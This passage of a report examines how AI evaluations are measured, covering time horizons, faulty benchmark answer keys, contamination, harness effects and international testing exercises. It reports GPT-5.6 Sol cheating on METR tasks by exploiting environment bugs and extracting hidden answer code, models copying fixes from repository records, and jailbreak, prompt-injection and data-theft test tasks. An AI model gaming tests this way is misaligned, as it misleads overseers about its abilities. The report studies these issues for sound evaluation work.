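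Errors in the human times also affect a model's score. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of 4. Some tasks labelled as 20 hours are therefore really 8-hour tasks. A model that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it has done, which matters most for models near the top of the range.

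Better results can even shorten the estimated horizon there. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes and fitted the curve again, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures on easy tasks, the curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% sooner.

These effects can't go into a sum of squares like the entries in the invented budget, because most of them lower the estimate instead of scattering it. To follow the GUM, METR would first correct the estimate and then give the uncertainty of the correction, but the size of the largest correction, for the human times, is still very uncertain. The alternatives METR tried mostly gave results inside its published intervals, which is reassuring but mainly reflects how wide those intervals are. One of the method's main authors wrote in a METR note on the limitations of time horizons (2026)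 that many people overstate its precision.

AISI uses the same approach for cybersecurity and states its measurand unusually well. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's set. But that set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Without failures on these tasks, AISI has to extrapolate beyond its data to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate falls.

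METR's measurements reached the same limit in May 2026, when it began warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs judged none of them useful. Tasks like this extend the range of the test, but people have to judge the results, so the grader probably contributes a larger share of the uncertainty.

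They also respond to a common complaint about the earlier tasks, which a computer could mark automatically. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that choosing tasks that can be marked this way favours tidy work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing much shorter horizons on the companies' real tasks. Differences in how the companies measured horizons may explain some of that gap, but METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. An interval around a horizon applies to tasks like METR's, and a software company's backlog may contain few of those.

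### When the scoring rule decides the result

Longer tasks don't help when a model cheats, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often did when METR tested it in June 2026. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task had ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. Its post on GPT-5.6 Sol gave three results (METR, 2026).

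| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three figures use the same attempts by the same model. Discarding the attempts in which it cheated left no data for several of the long tasks, so the interval for that figure extends to 11,400 hours, more than a year of continuous work. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement.

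An interval describes the uncertainty of one quantity, and each rule for scoring cheating defines a different measurand, so a single wide interval can't stand in for all three. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, solving 40 honestly, failing 30 honestly and cheating on 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the laboratory discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The intervals are roughly ±10, ±12 and ±9 points, and some of them overlap. With 10,000 attempts in the same proportions, they shrink to about ±1 point each and no longer overlap, so more data makes the disagreement clearer.

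The 40% is how often the model completes a task within the rules. The 70% is how often it gets a passing mark by any means, which might interest someone worried about a model that ignores restrictions. Neither quite measures the capability METR wanted to know about, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. In the example, its honest success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how many of the 30 attempts where it cheated would have succeeded honestly. The 57% is right only if the tasks it cheated on were no harder for it than the others, and a model may well cheat more when a task is hard.

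A laboratory could find out more by closing the loopholes and rerunning those tasks, although METR notes that the wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its strongest competitors in software and research abilities.

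## When the reference data or the test set-up is wrong

The intervals around these scores mostly do not account for errors in the answer key. In 2026, reviewers found many faulty questions in three of the most widely used tests of AI models.

### Two coding tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes if the fix passes automated tests that the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 that seemed sound, under the name SWE-bench Verified. AI developers began routinely reporting scores on it when they released their leading models.

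Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any faults they reported.

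They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the checks required a specific detail of the original repair. One set of checks requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the bug report, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the checks covered more than the bug report described. One original repair fixed three bugs, but the model is given the report of only one and fails if it doesn't fix the other two.

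The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model, o3, had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500 in the test. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%. The audit was also more likely to miss problems whose checks were too lax. If a problem's checks accepted an incorrect fix, o3 would probably have "solved" it, and the auditors would never have looked at it.

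OpenAI had selected the 500 problems itself, so finding faults in them was embarrassing, which makes the result more credible. But it also sells models that are scored on the test, and a developer whose scores have stopped rising has a reason to blame the test. OpenAI published some of the faulty problems in detail, so outsiders can check at least those.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks, but retracted that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the test. A parallel review, with five engineers per task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies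 between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If 5% of those are also broken, that would add about 3 percentage points to either review's percentage.

The best models' scores on these tasks rose in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, a suspiciously high score for a test with so many faults. In the agents' review, 4.1% of the tasks had checks that were too lax. About 23% had other faults, mostly requirements that the model had no fair way of knowing, so a model without inside knowledge or lucky guesses should score no more than about 77%.

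Some models seem to have looked up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, Cursor, which makes a coding tool and a competing model, found in an experiment that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed the records and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

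The retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them. So it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. This kind of rerun helps answer the same question METR faced when it had to decide how to score cheating.

### Errors in FrontierMath

Programmers wrote those bug reports and checks for each other, which explains many of the faults. That explanation doesn't apply to FrontierMath, a collection of problems that mathematicians wrote especially for AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs the test. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level.

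On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was higher, at 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version of 12 June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and dropped 12.

The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one.

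OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Like any developer of strong models, it also gains from a corrected answer key, because a strong model loses marks for right answers when the key is wrong. But a high error count reflects badly on Epoch's own test, so Epoch's figure of 42% is fairly believable.

In Tier 4, the review corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If right answers to those 19 problems earned no credit, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original tier. This affects comparisons between scores from before and after June 2026.

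### Contamination

A test can also stop working because of contamination, which means that its questions or answers have entered a model's training data, usually because somebody put them on the web. The model may then reproduce an answer from that data instead of working it out.

A test can change the language model it is supposed to measure, because the developer may train the next version on web pages that contain last year's questions. Metrologists normally assume that an instrument leaves the object unchanged or disturbs it in a way they can calculate, as when a voltmeter lowers a battery's voltage. The effect of training on test questions also persists afterwards, and it affects every other laboratory that uses the same questions.

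In the simplest case, a model has memorised a share $c$ of the questions and would solve a share $p$ of the others. Its score is

$$s = c + (1-c)\,p.$$

If model A has memorised a share $c$ = 30% of the questions and can solve a share $p$ = 60% of the rest, it scores 72%. Model B, which has memorised nothing and can solve 70%, ranks below it. A laboratory that knew $c$ could calculate $p$ from the score, much as it corrects for a lenient grader. Usually only the developer has the training data needed to estimate $c$, and even the developer may struggle, because copies and paraphrases of a question can appear anywhere in that data.

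OpenAI tried to detect contamination by questioning models. For each problem in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 had 15 turns to get OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to reveal what they remembered. GPT-5 knew the original repair, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. Given only the identification number of one problem, Gemini reproduced details of the bug report and the repair. All three models remembered at least some of the problems. But OpenAI published examples rather than a contamination rate for each model, so nobody can use the results to correct a score.

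Contamination is also a matter of degree. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a setting that the bug report didn't specify. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the setting had been introduced in about version 4.1 of Django, the software it was repairing. An experienced Django programmer might well know that too. Such knowledge is part of being skilled at repairing Django, but it inflates the score if the measurand is skill at repairing unfamiliar software.

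### Secret, renewed and generated questions

Testers can keep the questions secret, just as LNE withholds its reference answers until the systems have run. This is harder when a model runs on its developer's computers, because testers have to send the questions there. For data security, Epoch AI ran one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers, according to the notes in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The service failed so often that Epoch used only a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1 to 3, which gave a larger standard error.

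A tester can also use secret questions to look for contamination. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4 and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others, the opposite of what one would expect from cheating. In Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI had all the private problems but only some of the solutions. The model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. Tier 4 has so few problems that the difference there has a standard error of about 14 points, so the comparison would probably have detected only a very large effect.

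Keeping test questions secret makes results harder to compare between laboratories, because a second laboratory can't repeat the test unless the first shares them. Errors are probably also more likely to go unnoticed, since fewer people see the questions.

Another option is to publish the questions and use them only once. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* describes First Proof, in which 11 mathematicians set ten problems from unpublished research in February 2026 and kept the solutions encrypted for a week. In the organisers' own trial, publicly available models confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two held up when experts read them. OpenAI thought at least six of its proofs were probably correct, and mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one. This kind of test protects well against contamination, but the next round needs ten new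 problems, and nobody knows whether they will be as difficult.

Regularly renewed tests have the same problem. When OpenAI worried that its GPT-6 Astra model had already been exposed to the software vulnerabilities in a hacking test, it built a new version of the test using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. School mathematics contests have new problems every year, and Epoch AI uses ratings of each problem's difficulty to compare results across contests. But the International Mathematical Olympiad has only six problems a year, so one inaccurate rating can noticeably affect the comparison.

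Producers of chemical reference materials face a similar problem when a batch runs out. They measure the new batch alongside the old one so that earlier and later results remain comparable. A laboratory could do the same by running old models on both sets of questions. Suppose last year's model scores 60% on the old set and 52% on the new one. The new questions may be harder, or the model may have memorised some of the old ones. To separate the two explanations, the laboratory needs a model whose training ended before either set existed, so it would help to keep the weights of a few such models.

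A program can also generate questions, such as delivery schedules with different towns and times, and calculate the right answers. Results from different laboratories are then easier to compare, because two laboratories that each generate thousands of questions with the same program should get nearly the same average difficulty. However, this method works only for tasks where a program can calculate the answer, and a developer who obtains the program can train a model on any number of similar questions.

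Finally, a test can use questions that nobody has answered yet. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 mathematical conjectures associated with Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Models have to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two. An open problem has no answer to leak and no answer key to get wrong, though someone could still translate the conjecture into Lean incorrectly. Once someone publishes a solution, that problem is as vulnerable to contamination as any other.

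### One model, two harnesses

Even when the questions are sound and secret, the harness can greatly change the result. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that ARC Prize's results for Astra on 3 September 2026 were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. Suppose Astra works out that pushing a red block opens a door. In the Standard harness, it has to write this in its notes or work it out again later. In the Provider Adapter harness, its earlier private reasoning remains available between moves,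 and the software condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

Testers can also set how much reasoning Astra does before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings, four of which are in this table.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
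| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra still did 34 points better than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 with the adapter. The two influence quantities therefore interact, so a laboratory can't estimate their effects separately and add them up, as in a simple uncertainty budget.

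OpenAI had argued for the more generous settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). It objected that ARC Prize's official harness discarded a model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of a long game. With both settings changed, its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is reasonable because its own products keep the reasoning and condense long conversations, so the adapter measures the behaviour that customers will get.

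ARC Prize's case for the Standard harness is also reasonable. Every company's model gets the same minimal interface, so the scores are comparable, and ARC Prize believes a truly general AI should be able to manage with that interface. Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions as its competitors and 99.9% with its developer's own memory features. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, with labels.

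Averaging Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% to get 81% ± 19 points would not describe any version of Astra that people use. The laboratory has to include the harness in the definition of the measurand, as metrologists do with the temperature of the steel rod. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows what can go wrong otherwise. Many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%. The improvement was still very large, but much of the reported gap came from the harness.

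Strands Agents, an outside company that makes a harness, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with it, against an official 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and a fair comparison would need both scores to come from the same games. If the claim is even roughly right, Opus 5 is far better at these games than its official score suggests.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer separate them. FrontierMath's Tier 4 became saturated in 14 months. Epoch had written that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades, and the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%. On the corrected version, 量子位 reports 90.2%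 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for Astra in September.

Astra also solved the only problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. This similarity is good evidence of real mathematical ability, probably better than another point on the score.

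The rise from 5% to 97.6% reflects better models, a better answer key and a higher token limit. Epoch had raised the limit per problem tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens. The corrections to the key can't explain most of the rise, since scores of around 60% were already possible on the original tier. But the jump from 38% to 90% looks steeper than it would have if the key had been sound from the start.

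The 97.6% is also OpenAI's own figure, and OpenAI has seen some of the test's problems. The figure corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, and Fable 5's score corresponds to 37. Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable 5 did, they would differ on only three. Two equally good models that differed on three problems would split them 3–0, one way or the other, a quarter of the time, so the test can't show which model is better at mathematics.

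Fourteen months is very little time for a laboratory to get several countries to agree on a reference. INESIA took about a year just to present its roadmap. If laboratories spent three years agreeing on a set of difficult questions, the questions could well become too easy before anyone used them.

They could instead agree on the procedure and replace the questions. The agreement would cover who writes the questions, how many people check each answer, who may see them, which harness to use, and how to link one year's set to the next. None of that becomes obsolete when a new model comes out. It would let two laboratories compare models in the same year and give them some basis for comparing one year with the next, though it would not produce a single scale that lasts for decades, like the one for temperature.

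Saturation also matters less for some purposes than for others. It is a serious problem for anyone tracking the most capable models or checking whether they have reached a dangerous level of capability. But if a town hall wants to know whether a model can extract deadlines from calls for tenders, it doesn't matter if every good model scores 99%. The test is still useful, just as breathalysers are still worth testing even though most of them pass.

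### Looking after references

The strongest reply on behalf of metrology is that auditing and maintaining references is a metrology institute's job. National laboratories check their standards against those of other countries, record every change and warn users when an old value was wrong. Test builders have begun to do similar work. When Epoch found two faulty Tier 4 problems in January 2026, it regraded the old answers to one and reran the other on every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. It then adjusted the scores and gave the test a new version number.

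LNE would have an advantage over OpenAI in this work because it has no language model of its own to promote. It could also improve on how questions were chosen for the audit of SWE-bench Verified. That audit concentrated on questions that a model got wrong, so the resulting corrections would tend to raise scores. If LNE also audited a random sample of the questions that models got right, it would have a better chance of finding checks that accept bad answers.

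The work seems manageable for one test. If five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro, that would be 1,430 reviews. At a guessed two hours each, they would take 2,860 hours, less than half the time LNE's experts spent on standards committees in 2024. AI models can reduce the work by finding suspicious questions, though they may miss mistakes that they would make themselves. Finding the reviewers would be harder, since LNE doesn't employ research mathematicians in 20 specialities. It would also need an audit for each important test.

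Accurate references also matter more as models improve. If 1% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that gets 70% right will lose at most about a point, which hardly matters. But a perfect model scored with the same key will appear to fail 1% of the time. Calibration laboratories often want a reference to be about four times as accurate as the instrument they check with it. By that rule, confirming a 1% error rate in extracting deadlines would require a key with no more than about one wrong answer in 400.

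## What happens when several laboratories test the same model

A laboratory can check an answer key on its own, but it will struggle to find a mistake it makes the same way every time. Metrologists look for such mistakes through interlaboratory comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same object and compare their results.

### A comparison on nanoparticles

In the second half of 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and 16 members of NanoMesureFrance, a group that LNE co-founded, compared the software they use to measure nanoparticles. The members included L'Oréal, Michelin and LNE. According to LNE, each participant ran its own software on the same five samples and sets of microscope images, some harder than others. Some programs left most of the work to a person, while others were automatic and relied on AI.

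A material counts as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres, so the way a program outlines particles can decide the classification. If a program outlines 100 particles and finds 46 of them under 100 nm, the material isn't classified as a nanomaterial. But if ten of the 54 larger outlines are each a pair of small particles that touch, a program that separates them will count 66 small particles out of 110, or 60%, and the material will be classified as a nanomaterial. Each program would repeat its own result every time, so neither owner would suspect a problem before seeing the other's result.

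When the organiser has a reference value, it can also check whether the participants' stated uncertainties are realistic. A common score is

$$E_n = \frac{x_{\text{lab}} - x_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{U_{\text{lab}}^2 + U_{\text{ref}}^2}},$$

where $x$ is a result and $U$ its 95% uncertainty. If a company's software gives a median size of 94 ± 4 nm and the reference is 101 ± 3 nm, the score is −7/5, or −1.4. A score beyond 1 in either direction means that the results differ by more than their uncertainties can explain, so the company should look for an error or widen its interval. Without a reference value, the organiser can only compare participants with their own average or median, which doesn't help if most of them make the same mistake.

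LNE presented the results to the participants at the end of the year. Its activity report mentions an overview of the available technologies and a plan to recommend good practices, but gives no figures, so it doesn't show how the AI programs compared with people.

### Two language models in ten languages

Nine countries and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. France belongs to it through INESIA. Before the network's first meeting, in San Francisco, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on a single model. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls this trial a "proof-of-concept". The next exercise was much larger and, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), aimed to find out whether test results change when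 the same prompt is translated into another language.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. The English set had 251 attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, known as jailbreaks or prompt injections, and 448 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated the set into nine other languages, producing more than 6,000 translated prompts. Singapore ran two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in all ten languages. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. The institutes then had people grade the answers in languages they knew, and the human grade counted when it differed from the model's.

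On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model was which. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 points. On privacy, however, one model did about 8 points worse in English than in its best other language, and the other did about 14 points worse.

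The judge's reliability varied much more. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay, the figure was 5% or less. The disagreements most often arose when a model gave a warning followed by harmful advice, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

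France graded the French answers, and LNE's Agnès Delaborde is among the report's contributors. The French graders agreed with the judge about acceptability 97% of the time, so most of the 8.3% disagreement is probably about whether an answer was a refusal. One model was instructed to keep the password "Delta012" secret. When asked for the password, the model replied that it couldn't reveal it but that it was not "Delta012". The judge classified the secret as kept, even though the reply contained the password.

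Overall, both models did about as well in French as in English, with a gap of around one point. But they did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on prompt injections.

Japan published enough detail to show how a lenient judge affects a comparison between models. These figures cover 400 answers from each model and exclude the prompt injections.

| Japanese answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
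|---|---|---|
| Acceptable according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |
| Acceptable according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Unacceptable answers that the judge missed | 40 of 81 | 19 of 30 |

Model 2 scored higher under both kinds of grading, by 7.5 points with the judge and almost 13 with people. The judge never rejected an answer that people accepted, so all its errors are in one direction and a laboratory could correct for them. But the laboratory would need a separate correction for each language, because a judge that misses half of the bad answers in Japanese may miss far fewer in Malay. The real disagreement between the judge and people may also be larger, because the Japanese graders could see the judge's verdict while they worked.

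### What differed between the laboratories

This exercise was not an interlaboratory comparison in the metrological sense, because Singapore ran the models for the main results and each language generally had its own graders. A high disagreement rate in Japanese could mean that the judge is bad at Japanese or that the Japanese graders were stricter than the Malay ones. At least two teams would have to grade the same answers in the same language to tell which. Most languages had few graders and limited cross-checking, and some graders changed their minds when they saw an answer again.

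Vij and colleagues compared the grades for English answers with those for the corresponding answers in other languages. They attribute over 80% of the differences to what the model wrote and the rest to the graders. In one case attributed to the graders, a model explained in English and French, in similar detail, how someone might disable copyright protection. Only the English grader thought the answer too vague to act on.

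Local law also affects how an answer should be graded. Canadian graders assessed the Cantonese answers from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016. An answer that is a safety failure in one country could therefore be ordinary help in another. The country is part of the measurand (the quantity being measured), but the shared protocol didn't specify it.

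The language of the answers was another problem. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin, so its score for "safety in Cantonese" mostly describes answers in other languages.

Japan and Australia also ran the models themselves, in Japanese and Mandarin, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. This part of the exercise most resembles the nanoparticle comparison. In Japan's run, 63.7% of the prompt injections succeeded against one model in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. But the report's main findings don't compare these runs with Singapore's. They describe repeated runs in English and Japanese only as "sufficiently consistent" and don't give the size of the differences, which for a metrologist would have been one of the main results.

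### Agents, and which settings mattered

The network's third exercise tested agents in two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

To test for fraud and data leaks, two models were given 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, a harmless request led the model to a file with hidden instructions to steal data. Others tested for carelessness, such as sending information to the wrong person of the same name. The better model passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14% to 35%. With 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate near 46% has a 95% interval of about ±8 points, so most of the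 smaller differences between languages could be due to chance.

The pass rate is also hard to interpret. A model passes a malicious task by refusing it, but fails a harmless task if it refuses or, on some of them, if it can't operate the tools. A low score may therefore mean that the model is dangerous, overcautious or bad at using tools. Failures to carry out harmless tasks were common, at about 30% in English. Seah and colleagues think that separate rates for each type of task may be more meaningful.

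France addressed this problem. It supplied 13 of the fraud tasks, taken from the published benchmark AgentDojo, and graded the French results. It also ran the test on another model, on its own computers, with a different prompt for the judge. The original prompt told the judge to identify the type of task and then choose an outcome. France removed the first step, since the organisers already knew the type, and added a question about whether the tools had failed. Testers can use the answer to distinguish a model that declined to commit fraud from one that tried and couldn't.

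Agents were harder to judge than conversations. One judge model disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders.

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two more models on hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The three testers first ran a shared baseline, with ten attempts per puzzle and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then changed one setting at a time.

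| Setting | What the testers tried | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Cybench or Intercode | The largest of all |
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; little effect on Model F |
| Token limit | 2.5 or 5 million | Almost none |
| Prompt | Extra instructions on reasoning | None that was significant |
| Tools | Removing Python or Bash | None that was significant |

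Models E and F had the same temperature, but Model E's output could be much more random. Model F also had two other settings that stop a model from choosing very unlikely words, and Model E had no such limits.

Doubling Model E's token budget on Cybench hardly helped, even though the model had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. It seems to have used the extra tokens on approaches that weren't working. A tester who looked only at why attempts ended could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model needed a larger budget.

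These tests were too narrow to show that prompts and tools rarely matter. The testers tried only two changes of prompt, and Python and Bash can do many of the same tasks. Changing the software around the model can change its score by tens of points, as with the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses.

The statistical model behind these findings includes terms for the benchmark, the puzzle, the AI model and the settings, but not for the laboratory that ran the test. An interlaboratory comparison is meant to estimate that missing term. The settings varied also differed from tester to tester. If one laboratory had run all the high-temperature tests, a fault in its equipment would have looked like an effect of temperature.

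### A new name and a partial consensus

The network met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name drops "safety" and adds "measurement", which brings the network's stated purpose closer to LNE's work.

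UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, sets out what the members agreed in San Diego. Evaluators should first decide what they are evaluating for. They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, include estimates of uncertainty, and check for faults, for instance by reading transcripts. They should also consider different languages and cultures. Calibration laboratories would find these recommendations familiar, but many published benchmarks don't meet them. CAISI (2026), the American member, called the consensus "preliminary".

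The members did not agree on whether an evaluation needs a risk model, an account of how what is measured could lead to real-world harm. Such an account helps a laboratory choose what to test, but some evaluations, such as running a public benchmark, don't measure risk. The members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but not on how to do it. They also left open how much to publish and how flexible a standard report should be. They disagreed mostly about the choice of measurand and agreed mostly about what to do after choosing one.

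In July 2026 the network completed its first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers existing tests that a computer can mark, mainly tests of capability. It leaves out tests of agents, propensities and safeguards, and the interpretation of results. This scope is narrow for a network whose exercises had concentrated on safeguards and agents, but it covers the area where agreement was easiest.

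Within that scope, NAAIMES advises evaluators to record the model version, the company that serves it and the exact version of the test code, and to check automated judges against human grades. It also advises them to adjust their prompts on one part of the test and report results only from another, typically 20% to 30% of the questions. This prevents a laboratory from tuning its prompts to the questions it reports, but makes the results less precise. On a 500-question test where a model scores 80%, reporting on only 125 questions doubles the standard error, from 1.8 to 3.6 points. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a laboratory with a very large test can set aside a smaller share for tuning.

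The guide also says that laboratories should always grade answers in the same way, but may need different prompts for different models to find out the most each can do. Two laboratories could therefore follow the guide and still publish different scores for the same model, because one wrote better prompts.

When the guide came out, members also published papers on some of the open questions. France's INESIA wrote about what to test when money and time are short. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA advises starting from the decision the result will inform and running a quick test before an expensive one.

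### Shared procedures without a shared reference

By mid-2026 the network's members had used the same translated prompts, grading instructions, scoring sheets and baseline settings, and had agreed on much of what a report should contain, but they had not agreed on a unit of measurement. An "acceptable" answer in the language exercise and a "pass" in the agent exercise are different quantities, and neither can be converted into a time horizon or a score on a demand scale.

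They also had no reference value. In practice the human grades served as one, much like the conventional values that metrologists adopt by agreement. But a few graders in one country produced them, and nobody estimated their uncertainty. To detect a faulty set-up, NAAIMES recommends checking first results against scores published by the developer or others. This is sensible because a company that serves a model may use a compressed version or a shorter memory without making it obvious. But an independent laboratory can then end up relying on the developer's figure to decide whether its own equipment works.

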